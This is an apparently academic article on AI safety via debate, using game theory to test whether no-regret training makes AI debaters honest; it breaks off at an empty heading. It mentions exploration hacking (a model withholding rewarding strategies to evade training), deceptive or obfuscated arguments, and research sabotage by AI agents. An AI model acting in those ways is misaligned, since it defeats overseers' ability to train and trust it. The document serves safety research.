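# What no-regret training guarantees in debate and oversight games with a learned judge

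## Debate training, regret and three kinds of equilibrium

Debate is a method for training AI systems on questions whose answers are too hard for people to check directly. Two AI debaters argue about the answer to a question, a judge reads the exchange and names a winner, and the verdict sets each debater's reward. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method. In that version, the debaters take turns making short statements, and a human decides which of them gave the truest and most useful information. The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. If that holds, a debater that maximises its reward will tell the truth, and people will get reliable answers from systems whose work they could not have checked alone.

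*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with code review. One system writes a large change to a program, and the other claims that a particular function returns a wrong value on a certain input. The first traces the function step by step, and the second singles out one step, a call to a library. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the live system runs a different version. The judge then only has to look up a version number, not understand the rest of the program.

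The hope rests on a result from complexity theory. A judge with limited computing time who checks answers directly can settle problems in the class NP, whose solutions have short, checkable proofs. Irving and colleagues showed that the same judge, listening to two debaters who play optimally, can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that contains NP and is probably much larger. They also ran a small experiment in which agents competed to convince a classifier that sees only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. This classifier was already a learned judge, meaning a model that gives verdicts in a person's place.

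The PSPACE result assumes optimal play, and most later theoretical work is about which rules make optimal play honest for debaters with realistic computing power. The main obstacle is the obfuscated argument, a false argument whose flaw neither debater can find. For example, a debater might claim that a huge number is prime when it is the product of two large primes, then divide the possible factors into intervals and assert of each interval that it contains no factor. Both debaters can quickly test that the number is composite, so they know that one of these assertions is false, but they would have to factor the number to find out which. To address this, the protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues has the second debater only assign probabilities to the first debater's subclaims, and the first debater must then point to a probability that is wrong. In its *Computational Complexity Theory*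 agenda, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, still judged every protocol up to and including that one insufficient in some way. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer protocol that covers the same class of problems and makes honesty a dominant strategy, one that does best whatever the opponent does.

All of these theorems are about a game, and training may or may not end up where they apply. A winning honest strategy can exist without any guarantee that a learner will find it. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) object that earlier work largely analysed the game for a judge already known to both debaters and left out the learning. They construct cases in which opposed debaters cannot learn the right answers, while cooperating debaters learn them after a constant number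 of mistakes.

### The safety case and its equilibrium claims

The gap between game and training is clearest in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), which tries to bridge it. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a stated setting. The paper outlines one for an AI agent that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage the research, for instance by producing false results. The company trains the agent by debate, with a simulated human judge, and keeps training it during deployment.

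The argument has four steps. First, training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game. Second, in any such equilibrium, the agent answers wrongly in at most a small fraction of cases. Third, continued training keeps the error rate from drifting. Fourth, the remaining errors are tolerable in the setting. Honesty here means giving correct answers. The equilibrium is between whole policies, meaning neither debater could raise its expected payoff by adopting different weights.

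The protocol theorems bear on the second step. For the first, Buhl and colleagues offer evidence in three parts, and it gets thinner as it goes:

- Efficient models that play the equilibrium have to exist. A proof about the protocol would establish this.
- Training has to have settled somewhere. The sign would be diminishing returns from further training, along with outputs that look roughly reasonable.
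- The place where it settled has to be a global equilibrium and not merely a local one. The support here is that equilibria of small "tabular" leader-follower games, whose strategies fit in a table, are quick to compute. The sketch concedes that debate is not such a game.

They guess that the third part would fail mainly through exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain rewarding strategies so that training cannot reinforce them. They call this "mostly a hunch". Ruling out exploration hacking would take evidence that the models have left no high-reward strategy untried. They call the lack of any robust method for getting that evidence "a major gap". They also say that gradient descent could get stuck in a local optimum, and they have no good evidence against this. The alignment team at UK AISI lists the same gap among its open problems, because its guarantees concern the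 equilibria of games and it still needs a way to connect converged training to those equilibria. The team notes that learning theory can make this connection only where everything is convex.

Even if researchers closed these gaps and each debater provably learned about as well as any learner could, one difficulty unrelated to exploration hacking would remain. "Equilibrium" has several meanings in game theory, and good learning by every player guarantees, in general, only one of the weakest.

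### Payoffs, strategies and regret

The game has finitely many players, each with $N$ strategies. In debate, a strategy is a complete policy that fixes what the debater writes for every question and every state of the transcript. If player $i$ uses strategy $a_i$ and the others use $a_{-i}$, player $i$ receives the payoff $u_i(a_i, a_{-i})$. A mixed strategy $x_i$ is a probability distribution over player $i$'s strategies, and $u_i(x_i, x_{-i})$ is player $i$'s expected payoff when all players draw independently from their mixed strategies.

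A Nash equilibrium is a set of mixed strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by deviating alone:

$$u_i(a_i', x_{-i}) \le u_i(x_i, x_{-i}) \quad \text{for every player } i \text{ and every strategy } a_i'.$$

John Nash proved that every finite game has at least one Nash equilibrium. Computing one is complete for the complexity class PPAD even with two players, so there is no fast general method unless every problem in that class can be solved quickly. Kandasamy notes in *Learning in games* that players rarely solve for an equilibrium, and that it is more realistic to model them as learners in repeated play.

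Regret is the usual yardstick for a learner. Let the game run for $T$ rounds, with player $i$ using the mixed strategy $x_i^t$ in round $t$. The external regret is the average amount the player would have gained by using the best single strategy throughout, with the others' play held as it was:

$$R_i^{\text{ext}} = \max_{a'} \; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[u_i(a', x_{-i}^t) - u_i(x_i^t, x_{-i}^t)\Big].$$

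Swap regret compares the player with a larger set of alternatives. Choose a rule $\phi$ that assigns a substitute to each strategy on the list, and let $\phi(x_i^t)$ be the mixed strategy that results when every strategy passes its probability to its substitute. Then

$$R_i^{\text{swap}} = \max_{\phi} \; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[u_i(\phi(x_i^t), x_{-i}^t) - u_i(x_i^t, x_{-i}^t)\Big].$$

A rule that replaces everything by the same strategy gives back external regret, so swap regret is never the smaller of the two. It can be strictly larger, and much depends on the difference. Consider one player with three strategies, facing an opponent who alternates between L and R:

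| Strategy | Payoff against L | Payoff against R |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| C | 0 | 0.8 |

Suppose the player's choices have become correlated with the opponent's, so that it plays A in the L rounds and C in the R rounds. Its average payoff is 0.8. Playing only A would have earned 0.4, only B 0.5, and only C 0.4, so the player has no external regret. Yet it played a strictly dominated strategy half the time, since B earns 0.1 more than A whatever the opponent does. The player does have swap regret, because replacing every A with B and keeping C would have raised the average to 0.85.

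If A is a dishonest way of arguing and B is its honest counterpart, a learner trained only to minimize external regret has no incentive to change. Whether the opponent would keep alternating depends on its own payoffs, which the table doesn't show.

### Multiplicative weights

Simple algorithms achieve low external regret against any opponent. James Hannan described the first in 1957. The textbook example today is multiplicative weights, also called Hedge or randomised weighted majority. Scale the payoffs to lie between 0 and 1 and write $\ell_a^t = 1 - u_i(a, x_{-i}^t)$ for the loss that strategy $a$ would have brought in round $t$. The algorithm then works as follows:

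1. Give every strategy the weight 1.
2. In each round, play each strategy with probability proportional to its weight.
3. After the round, multiply the weight of each strategy $a$ by $(1-\eta)^{\ell_a^t}$, where $\eta$ is a small step size, and return to step 2.

Strategies that would have done badly lose weight quickly, and those that would have done well keep most of theirs. Hoefer, in *Learning and Correlated Equilibria*, gives the guarantee: with $\eta = \sqrt{\ln N / T}$ the total regret over $T$ rounds is at most $2\sqrt{T \ln N}$, so that

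$$R_i^{\text{ext}} \le 2\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{T}}.$$

The proof tracks the sum of the weights, $W^t$. If $L^t$ is the algorithm's expected loss in round $t$, the update multiplies the sum by at most $1 - \eta L^t$. The sum starts at $N$, so after $T$ rounds it is at most $N e^{-\eta L}$, where $L$ is the algorithm's total loss. It is also at least the weight of the best single strategy, which is $(1-\eta)^{L_{\min}}$ if that strategy's total loss is $L_{\min}$. Comparing the two bounds and taking logarithms gives $L - L_{\min} \le \ln N/\eta + \eta T$ for $\eta \le 1/2$, and the chosen step size makes the right-hand side $2\sqrt{T\ln N}$. (If the chosen step size is larger than $1/2$, this bound exceeds $T$ and holds trivially.) The proof assumes nothing about how the opponents behave, so they may be learning too, or playing to exploit the algorithm.

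A no-regret learning rule is one whose average external regret goes to zero whatever the other players do. The number of rounds needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of strategies. Bringing the bound on average regret down to 0.01 takes about 276,000 rounds with a thousand strategies and about twice that with a million. For language games, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, count $2^n$ possible responses, with $n$ in the hundreds or thousands. At $n = 1{,}000$, reaching the same bound would take a conceivable 28 million rounds, but storing a weight for every response would be impossible. They avoid storing these weights by assuming an oracle that returns a best response to the opponent's past play with random noise added, and they show that this is enough for external regret of the same order. Whether training an actual language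 model has low regret is a separate question, since its payoff is not a convex function of its weights.

### From low regret to equilibrium

When everyone learns this way, the results describe averages over the whole run of play, and stating them requires two weaker notions of equilibrium. Each is a joint distribution $\sigma$ over combinations of strategies, in which the players' choices may be correlated. In the standard picture, a mediator draws a combination from $\sigma$ and privately tells each player its own part.

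A coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) is a joint distribution from which no player gains by switching to one fixed strategy before hearing its part. In an $\varepsilon$-approximate CCE no player gains more than $\varepsilon$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\sigma}\big[u_i(a_i', a_{-i})\big] \le \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\sigma}\big[u_i(a_i, a_{-i})\big] + \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } i \text{ and } a_i'.$$

In a correlated equilibrium (CE), a player also cannot gain by deviating after hearing its part. The formula is the same, except that $\phi(a_i)$ replaces the fixed $a_i'$, and it must hold for every substitution rule $\phi$. Robert Aumann introduced the CE in 1974, and Hervé Moulin and Jean-Philippe Vial introduced the CCE in 1978.

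The link to learning takes a few lines, which Barakat (2025), in *Learning (Coarse)-Correlated Equilibria in General-Sum Games*, sets out in full. Let $\bar\sigma$ be the time-averaged joint play: pick one of the $T$ rounds at random, then draw every player's strategy independently from the mixed strategies of that round. Now let player $i$ switch to the fixed strategy $a_i'$. By the definition of $\bar\sigma$, the gain is

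$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\bar\sigma}\big[u_i(a_i', a_{-i}) - u_i(a_i, a_{-i})\big] = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[u_i(a_i', x_{-i}^t) - u_i(x_i^t, x_{-i}^t)\Big] \le R_i^{\text{ext}}.$$

If every player's average regret is at most $\varepsilon$, then no player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ in this way, so $\bar\sigma$ is an $\varepsilon$-approximate CCE. This follows directly from the definitions, since external regret and CCE express the same condition, one for a history of play and the other for a distribution.

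A similar argument applies to swap regret. A player who deviates from $\bar\sigma$ after hearing its part is applying a substitution rule, and its gain equals the average gain per round it would have made by applying that rule throughout the actual history. Swap regret is the largest such average over all substitution rules. So if every player's swap regret is at most $\varepsilon$, the time-averaged play is an $\varepsilon$-approximate CE.

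This stronger guarantee can take far more rounds of training. *The Hidden Game Problem* (Buzaglo, Golowich and Hazan, 2025), which takes AI debate as one of its motivations, compares the known algorithms. The classic one, due to Blum and Mansour, has average swap regret of order $\sqrt{N \ln N / T}$ after $T$ rounds with $N$ strategies. The number of rounds it needs therefore grows roughly in proportion to $N$, whereas for external regret it grows only with $\ln N$. This makes the algorithm infeasible when the strategies are all possible arguments.

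Neither argument establishes a Nash equilibrium, which also requires the joint distribution to be independent across players. Low external regret on both sides brings the players' average play to a Nash equilibrium in a two-player game whose payoffs always add up to the same number, but it need not do so in a general-sum game, where the players can gain or lose together.

Barakat's notes contain a two-by-two game in which one can check all three kinds of equilibrium. Two drivers meet at a crossing. Each cell gives driver 1's payoff, then driver 2's.

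| | Driver 2 stops | Driver 2 goes |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver 1 stops** | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Driver 1 goes** | 1, 0 | −5, −5 |

The game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one driver always goes and the other always stops. In the third, each driver goes with probability 1/6. This leaves the other driver indifferent, because going earns 5/6 · 1 − 1/6 · 5 = 0, the same as stopping. The drivers then collide in 1 of every 36 meetings on average.

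Now suppose there is a traffic light that shows green to one driver and red to the other, each way half the time. A driver who sees green knows that the other has red, so going earns 1 and stopping earns 0. A driver who sees red would earn −5 by going and earns 0 by stopping. Neither driver gains by disobeying, so the light's distribution is a CE. It is also a CCE, because following the light earns 0.5 on average, against 0 for always stopping and −2 for always going. It is not a Nash equilibrium, because the drivers' choices are not independent. Each driver's marginal, meaning its own distribution of play taken alone, is to go half the time. If the drivers kept these marginals but chose independently, without the light, they would collide in a quarter of their meetings and average −1 each.

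The reverse implications always hold. Every Nash equilibrium is a CE, because when players choose independently, a player's own strategy gives no information about the others' strategies. Every CE is a CCE, because a CE rules out gains from any substitution rule, including switching to a fixed strategy. CE and CCE coincide in this game, as they do whenever each player has only two strategies, because replacing "stop" with "go" and keeping "go" unchanged is the same as always going. They can differ only when some player has at least three strategies, as in the table with A, B and C.

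Some correlated equilibria are not mixtures of Nash equilibria. Suppose the light sometimes shows red to both drivers, so that (go, stop), (stop, go) and (stop, stop) each occur a third of the time. A driver who sees red faces even odds that the other is going and would average −2 by going, so everyone still obeys the light. No mixture of the three Nash equilibria produces this distribution, because the only one in which both drivers sometimes stop at once also has collisions.

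### Correlation without communication

Two debaters' play becomes correlated during training because they share a history. They have no physical device that both can see, like a traffic light, and they don't need to exchange messages about how to play.

Suppose the two drivers are learners, and that in odd-numbered rounds driver 1 goes and driver 2 stops, while in even-numbered rounds they do the reverse. Within any one round, their actions are uncorrelated, because each driver just follows its own learning rule. Averaged over the run, though, their joint play is exactly the traffic light's distribution. The correlation arises because $\bar\sigma$ is defined by picking a round at random and then drawing the strategies, so the round number plays the role of the light.

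Learning rules produce such patterns by themselves. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk (2012), in *No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play*, discuss a game in which two players earn something only if they choose the same side. Each player follows fictitious play, a rule that always gives the best reply to the opponent's average past behaviour. If they start on opposite sides, the symmetry of the payoffs makes both switch in the same rounds, and they miss each other forever. They never communicate and never intend to coordinate, yet their choices are perfectly correlated. (Fictitious play is not a no-regret rule, and here each player's average regret stays above 0.58. A no-regret learner would eventually break the pattern. It would have no reason to break the alternation at the crossing, which leaves neither driver with any regret.)

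In debate training, the shared history is the training run. At any step, the critic's weights reflect its opponent's past answers, and the opponent's weights reflect the critic's past attacks. A misleading style of argument can therefore be common in exactly the stretches of training when the critic is looking for something else. The shared history also makes a steady reward curve weaker evidence in the safety case. The alternating drivers each earn a steady 0.5 on average, and neither could have done better with any fixed strategy. Their reward curve, smoothed over a few rounds, would look as if training had converged, even though neither driver's behaviour ever settles.

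Viossat and Zapechelnyuk call the set of CCEs typically large and show that a CCE can put all of its weight on strictly dominated strategies. They conclude that knowing average play converges to this set often reveals very little about what the players will actually do. A CE, as Barakat notes, never puts weight on a strictly dominated strategy. If a single honest strategy did strictly better than every alternative whatever the opponent did, no CCE could be dishonest, since a player would gain by always playing that strategy instead. A weaker theorem might show only that each dishonest strategy is strictly dominated by some honest one, as A is by B in the table above. That would not rule out a dishonest CCE if the debaters' payoffs were no longer strictly opposed, as the debate theorems assume they are. Monnot and Piliouras also prove a strong equivalence between no-regret dynamics and CCEs,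 so the set is not just a loose outer limit on what learning can do.

Researchers have not settled on which notion of equilibrium to use for debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove honesty for Stackelberg equilibria, in which one debater commits to a strategy and the other replies to it. Li and colleagues prove it for dominant strategies, and argue that training for these is more stable and tractable. Sornwanee (2026), in *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates*, assumes subgame perfect equilibrium, in which every player's plan stays optimal after any possible sequence of moves. In his model, the debaters mainly want their answer chosen but slightly prefer the human to be wrong, and the truth is slightly easier to support than a falsehood. Under these assumptions, all the debaters answer truthfully if their number is even and lie if it is odd. UK AISI's *Economic Theory and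 Game Theory* agenda lists as an open question which solution concepts are correct for interactions between AI systems.

Low external regret makes the coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) the natural starting point for analyzing debaters that learn by repeated play. The dishonest weight of a joint distribution is the probability it gives to outcomes in which some player uses a dishonest strategy. A designer may have proved that every Nash equilibrium of a debate game has zero dishonest weight. Can a CCE of the same game still have positive dishonest weight?

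## Why low regret is enough when the debaters' rewards are exactly opposed

When the debaters' rewards are exactly opposed and every Nash equilibrium is honest, a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) puts no weight on dishonest strategies. This is because the two marginals of any CCE in a two-player zero-sum game form a Nash equilibrium, so neither marginal can put any probability on a dishonest strategy.

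The proof consists of adding two inequalities. Write $a$ for debater 1's strategies and $b$ for debater 2's, let $x$ and $y$ be their marginals in the joint distribution $\sigma$, and let $\bar u$ be debater 1's average payoff under $\sigma$. If debater 1 switches to a fixed strategy $a'$, it plays $a'$ whatever debater 2 does, so the correlation between their choices no longer matters and it earns $u_1(a', y)$. Suppose debater 1 can gain at most $e_1$ by such a switch, and debater 2 at most $e_2$. Since $u_2 = -u_1$,

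$$\max_{a'} u_1(a', y) \le \bar u + e_1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad -\min_{b'} u_1(x, b') \le -\bar u + e_2.$$

Adding them removes $\bar u$:

$$\max_{a'} u_1(a', y) - \min_{b'} u_1(x, b') \le e_1 + e_2.$$

The left-hand side is the duality gap. The payoff $u_1(x,y)$ from independent play lies between its two terms, so neither debater can gain more than $e_1 + e_2$ by deviating from $(x,y)$. With zero regret, $(x,y)$ is an exact Nash equilibrium. The correlation between the debaters' play entered only through $\bar u$, which cancelled because one debater's average payoff is minus the other's. In a general-sum game, the two average payoffs need not sum to zero, so they need not cancel.

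Game theorists have long known this result. MacQueen (2023), in *A Proof that Coarse Correlated Equilibrium Implies Nash Equilibrium*, shows that if both regrets are at most $\varepsilon$, the marginals form a $2\varepsilon$-approximate equilibrium. *Scale-Invariant Fast Convergence in Games* (2026) states the result using the sum of the two regrets, which can differ, and *Corrupted Learning Dynamics in Games* (2024) credits this form to Freund and Schapire. The result applies to debates with several turns because a strategy here is a complete policy. *Zero-sum Polymatrix Markov Games* (2023) also proves the $2\varepsilon$ version directly for two-player zero-sum games that move through a sequence of states.

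In a CCE of a zero-sum game, the players' marginal strategies form a Nash equilibrium, but their moves can still be correlated. Suppose two rock-paper-scissors players always tie, on each of the three moves a third of the time. Both average 0, and switching to any fixed move would also average 0, so this is a CCE. Its marginals are the equilibrium strategies, although independent players using them would tie only a third of the time. It isn't a CE, because a player told to play rock knows that the other will play rock too and would switch to paper.

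The marginals also have a guarantee against opponents that did not appear in training. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, a zero-sum game has a value $v$ such that debater 1 can guarantee itself at least $v$ on average, and debater 2 can hold it to at most $v$. The best reply to $y$ therefore earns at least $v$, and the bound on the duality gap then implies that $x$ earns at least $v - e_1 - e_2$ against any opponent.

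If $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the exact regrets, the inequality becomes an equality. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk use this equality to show that the duality gap vanishes under a continuous-time version of fictitious play. Since the gap is never negative, neither is the sum of the regrets, so both players in a zero-sum game can't have negative regret at the same time. The drivers at the crossing can, because their game isn't zero-sum, and obeying the traffic light gives each of them a regret of 0 − 0.5 = −0.5.

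### Payoffs that differ without changing the incentives

If the judge assigns debater 1 a winning probability of $p$ and debater 2 the remaining $1 - p$, their payoffs sum to 1, so the game is constant-sum. Subtracting ½ from each payoff makes it zero-sum without changing how strategies compare.

Even a large extra payoff for debater 1 leaves its regret unchanged if that payoff depends only on what debater 2 does. Regret compares debater 1's strategies while holding debater 2's play fixed, so the extra payoff cancels. Multiplying a debater's payoffs by a positive number multiplies its regret by the same number. Both changes preserve the sets of Nash equilibria, CEs and CCEs. Heyman and Gupta (2019) wrote out the proof for Nash equilibria in *On the Computation of Strategically Equivalent Rank-0 Games* because they could find the result stated only without proof.

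A strategically zero-sum game is one that such changes can turn into a zero-sum game. It can leave the players plenty to gain together. Suppose each debater can attack its opponent's argument or go easy on it, and going easy costs a debater 0.1 and brings its opponent 0.3:

| | Debater 2 attacks | Debater 2 goes easy |
|---|---|---|
| **Debater 1 attacks** | 0, 0 | 0.3, −0.1 |
| **Debater 1 goes easy** | −0.1, 0.3 | 0.2, 0.2 |

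This is a prisoner's dilemma, and both debaters would do better if both went easy. If we subtract 0.2 from each debater's payoff whenever its opponent goes easy, the two cells on the diagonal become 0, 0, the other two become 0.1, −0.1 and −0.1, 0.1, and the game is zero-sum. In both games, going easy lowers a debater's payoff by 0.1 whatever the other does, so low-regret debaters will end up attacking nearly all the time. The guarantee can therefore hold even when the total reward varies with play.

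There is a simple criterion for when it does break. As Heyman and Gupta (2019) show in *Rank Reduction in Bimatrix Games*, a game is strategically zero-sum if for some positive weight $\gamma$ the weighted total splits into one part for each player's strategy:

$$u_1(a,b) + \gamma\, u_2(a,b) = p(a) + q(b).$$

We can check a two-by-two table by adding each player's payoffs on one diagonal and subtracting those on the other. A positive $\gamma$ works only if the two players' results have opposite signs or are both zero. At the crossing, driver 1's payoffs give 0 − 5 − 0 − 1 = −6, and driver 2's also give −6, so no positive $\gamma$ works. In a larger game, a single $\gamma$ has to work for every pair of rows and columns. The algorithm in the *Rank-0 Games* paper checks a whole table in time proportional to its number of cells. This is fast for ordinary games, but a table of all debate policies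 is far too large to check this way.

We could instead assume only that the debaters' preferences are opposed, so that whatever is better for one is worse for the other. Aumann asserted in 1987 that such games are zero-sum up to a rescaling of payoffs. Textbooks repeated this without proof until Adler, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou gave two proofs in *A Note on Strictly Competitive Games*. Their condition is that whenever the players change their mixed strategies, either both expected payoffs stay the same or one rises and the other falls. Khan, Pedersen and Schrittesser (2024), in *Two-Person Adversarial Games are Zero-Sum*, extend the theorem beyond finite games and warn that preferences can be opposed over pure strategies without being opposed over mixed ones.

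Suppose a debate has three possible outcomes, with rewards (0, 1), (0.5, 0.9) and (1, 0) for debaters 1 and 2. The debaters rank the outcomes in opposite orders. But debater 1 is indifferent between the middle outcome and a fair coin flip between the other two, while debater 2 prefers the middle outcome, which gives it 0.9 instead of an expected 0.5. So a reward formula that transforms one debater's score nonlinearly can stop the rewards from being exactly opposed, even if it preserves that debater's ranking of the outcomes.

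### Outside the class

Moulin and Vial (1978) proved the classic result about this class in *Strategically zero-sum games*. A Nash equilibrium is completely mixed if every player plays every one of their strategies with positive probability. Strategically zero-sum games are exactly the games whose completely mixed equilibria cannot be improved upon by a large family of correlation schemes, including Aumann's.

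One half of this is easy to see when the Nash equilibrium is unique, because the marginals of any CCE must then be the equilibrium strategies. The zero-sum part of the payoffs has an average equal to its value, and the remaining terms depend only on the marginals, so both players get their equilibrium payoffs. The crossing illustrates the other half, because the traffic light gives both drivers higher payoffs than the completely mixed equilibrium does.

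If every Nash equilibrium is honest and the game has any dishonest strategies, those strategies have probability zero in every equilibrium. No equilibrium is then completely mixed, so the theorem doesn't apply. The theorem therefore doesn't show that dishonest play can survive whenever the debaters' game is outside the class.

Nor does the collapse to Nash have to fail. Viossat (2003), in *Geometry, Correlated Equilibria and Zero-Sum Games*, studies a wider class of two-player games in which the marginals of every CE form a Nash equilibrium. One of his examples, from Bernheim, is not equivalent to any zero-sum game:

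| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 7 | 2, 5 | 7, 0 |
| **Middle** | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | 5, 2 |
| **Bottom** | 7, 0 | 2, 5 | 0, 7 |

Viossat's result is about CEs, but in this game the Nash equilibrium in the middle is also the only CCE. Let $r$ be the probability of the middle cell and $s$ the total probability of the four corners. Player 1 would earn an average of 5 minus twice the probability of Centre by always playing Middle, and player 2 would earn an average of 5 minus twice the probability of Middle by always playing Centre. Those two probabilities add up to $1 + r - s$, so the players' earnings from these deviations would total $8 - 2r + 2s$. Their actual earnings total $7 - r$. In a CCE neither player can gain by deviating, so $8 - 2r + 2s \le 7 - r$, which simplifies to $1 + 2s \le r$. Since $r$ is a probability, it must equal 1.

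Moulin and Vial's own example goes the other way. Forges and Ray (2024), in *‘Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies’*, reproduce it:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 4, 1 |
| **Middle** | 1, 4 | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 7 |

Repeatedly removing strictly dominated strategies leaves only Top and Left, so this pair is the unique CE and the unique Nash equilibrium, and it gives each player 3. If the players instead spend a third of their time in each of the three diagonal cells, each averages 4, while the best fixed deviation gives only 8/3. This is therefore a CCE, although two thirds of its play is outside the only Nash equilibrium. That Nash equilibrium is also not completely mixed.

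Such gaps also occur in standard economic models. Moulin, Ray and Sen Gupta, in *Improving Nash by Coarse Correlation*, describe a class of games, with applications to duopoly and the provision of public goods, in which no CE improves on the Nash payoffs but some CCEs do. Low swap regret would rule out those gains and low external regret does not. (With more players, even CEs gain ground: Rudov, Sandomirskiy and Yariv (2026), in *Extreme Equilibria*, prove that correlation can generically improve any Nash equilibrium in which three or more players randomize, for nearly any objective. A judge in training would be a third player.)

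When the debaters' rewards aren't exactly opposed, one has to look at the particular game or measure how far the rewards are from exact opposition.

### Almost opposed rewards

Let $u_2 = -u_1 + d$, where $d$ depends on both debaters' strategies and always lies between $-D$ and $D$. The deviation $d$ might come, for example, from a penalty on one debater's style. Debater 1's inequality stays as it was. For debater 2, low regret now means that for every $b'$

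$$-u_1(x,b') + d(x,b') \le -\bar u + \bar d + e_2,$$

where $\bar d$ is the average of $d$ under $\sigma$. The two $d$ terms can differ by at most $2D$, so $u_1(x,b') \ge \bar u - e_2 - 2D$. Adding debater 1's inequality gives

$$\max_{a'} u_1(a', y) - \min_{b'} u_1(x, b') \le e_1 + e_2 + 2D.$$

The marginals are thus within $e_1 + e_2 + 2D$ of equilibrium in the zero-sum part of the game, where the payoffs are $u_1$ and $-u_1$. Before measuring $D$, one can remove any part of $d$ that depends on only one debater's strategy. A part that depends on debater 1's strategy cancels, while one that depends on debater 2's must be subtracted from $u_1$, which slightly changes the zero-sum part.

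To turn this into a statement about honesty, suppose debater 2 has an honest strategy that holds every dishonest strategy of debater 1 to at most $v - g$ and every other strategy to at most $v$. The margin $g$ measures how badly dishonesty loses against a competent honest opponent. If debater 1 is dishonest with probability $w_1$, its marginal earns at most $v - g w_1$ against that opponent. The best reply to $y$ earns at least $v$. The duality gap is therefore at least $g w_1$, and

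$$w_1 \le \frac{e_1 + e_2 + 2D}{g}.$$

If debater 1 has a matching honest strategy against debater 2's dishonesty, the best reply to $y$ earns at least $v + g w_2$, and the same bound applies to $w_1 + w_2$. The probability that at least one debater is dishonest is at most $w_1 + w_2$, so the bound applies to that probability too.

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, each regret is 0.01, $D = 0.02$ and $g = 0.2$, the bound is (0.01 + 0.01 + 0.04)/0.2 = 30%. With exactly opposed rewards, it would be 10%. If training eliminated both regrets but left $D$ unchanged, the bound would still be 20%, so a deviation of 0.02 adds twice as much to the bound as the two regrets combined. At $D = 0.1$, the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. A bound of 1% requires the regrets and $2D$ to total at most 0.002.

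The regret part of the bound is tight. In a game where each debater loses $g$ to the other whenever it is dishonest, its regret is exactly $g$ times its dishonest weight. The part from $D$ is a worst case, because in the same game any $D$ below $g/2$ leaves honesty strictly better for both debaters, and dishonesty can persist only through leftover regret.

The weak point of the argument is the margin, which can be very small for a policy that lies only occasionally. A policy that lies on one question in twenty and loses 0.4 each time has a margin of only 0.02. It is better to count dishonest answers. If the margin of $g$ holds on each question separately, the same calculation bounds the share of debates in which a debater is dishonest, and the 30% applies to that share. This bound still allows a debater to lie on one question in a hundred and choose the important ones.

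Margins also vary with the kind of lie. The bound applies separately to any group of strategies with a known margin, so lies that lose by 0.5 can make up at most 12% of play in the example. For obfuscated arguments, whose flaw the honest opponent can't find, the margin may be close to zero, and then the bound puts no useful limit on how often they are played, even if regret is low and $D$ is small. A learned judge with a blind spot can make the margin negative.

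### What a player can secure

One guarantee holds in every game, even when the rewards are far from opposed. Let $s_i$ be the highest average payoff that player $i$ can secure with a mixed strategy, whatever the other players do. In a CCE, the player can't gain by switching to that strategy, so it already earns at least $s_i$. If its regret is $e_i$, it earns at least $s_i - e_i$. This argument uses only the player's own regret, so it holds even if the opponents aren't learning.

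This means that if honest argument secures a win rate of one half, low-regret training will give the debater a reward of at least about one half. But the debater may not earn that reward by arguing honestly. The guarantee is only a lower bound on reward, and excluding dishonesty also requires an upper bound on what dishonesty can earn. In a constant-sum game, the opponent's guarantee provides that upper bound. Debater 1 can secure $v$ and debater 2 can hold it to $v$, so debater 1 can't earn more by other means.

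In a general-sum game, the rewards that players can guarantee themselves can add up to less than they get. In Moulin and Vial's three-by-three game, player 1 can guarantee 2.5 by playing Top three quarters of the time and Middle otherwise, and player 2 can guarantee 2.5 in the same way with Left and Right. In the diagonal CCE, each player gets 4, while two thirds of their play is on strategies that no Nash equilibrium uses. Similarly, if two debaters each average 0.55 when honesty guarantees only 0.5, the extra reward could come from honest or dishonest play.

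## Which training rewards break the opposition between debaters

If a frozen judge's verdict is the only source of reward, Alice receives her winning probability $r$, Bob receives $1-r$, and the two are exactly opposed. Most training runs add other terms, such as deductions for length or a KL penalty, which grows as a model's outputs move away from those of a reference model. Let $a$ be Alice's policy and $b$ Bob's, and write the rewards as

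$$u_A = r(a,b) - d_A(a,b), \qquad u_B = 1 - r(a,b) - d_B(a,b),$$

where $d_A$ and $d_B$ are the deductions, and a negative deduction is a bonus. The total is $1 - d_A - d_B$. By the earlier criterion, the game stays strategically zero-sum if this total splits into one part for each debater's policy.

| Reward term | Strategically zero-sum? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Length or format deduction, neither debater sees the other's text | Yes | Each deduction depends on one policy |
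| Penalty that replaces the whole reward | Generally not | The opponent's reward still follows the verdict |
| Draw that costs both debaters | Generally not | Draws depend on both policies |
| Bonus for both when the verdict is right | Generally not | Accuracy depends on both policies |
| KL penalty, neither debater sees the other's text | Yes | Each penalty depends on one policy |
| KL or length penalty on a reply | Generally not | The first text affects the cost of the reply |
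| KL penalty, each debater credited with the other's | Yes | The rewards add up to 1 again |

### Deductions and overwritten rewards

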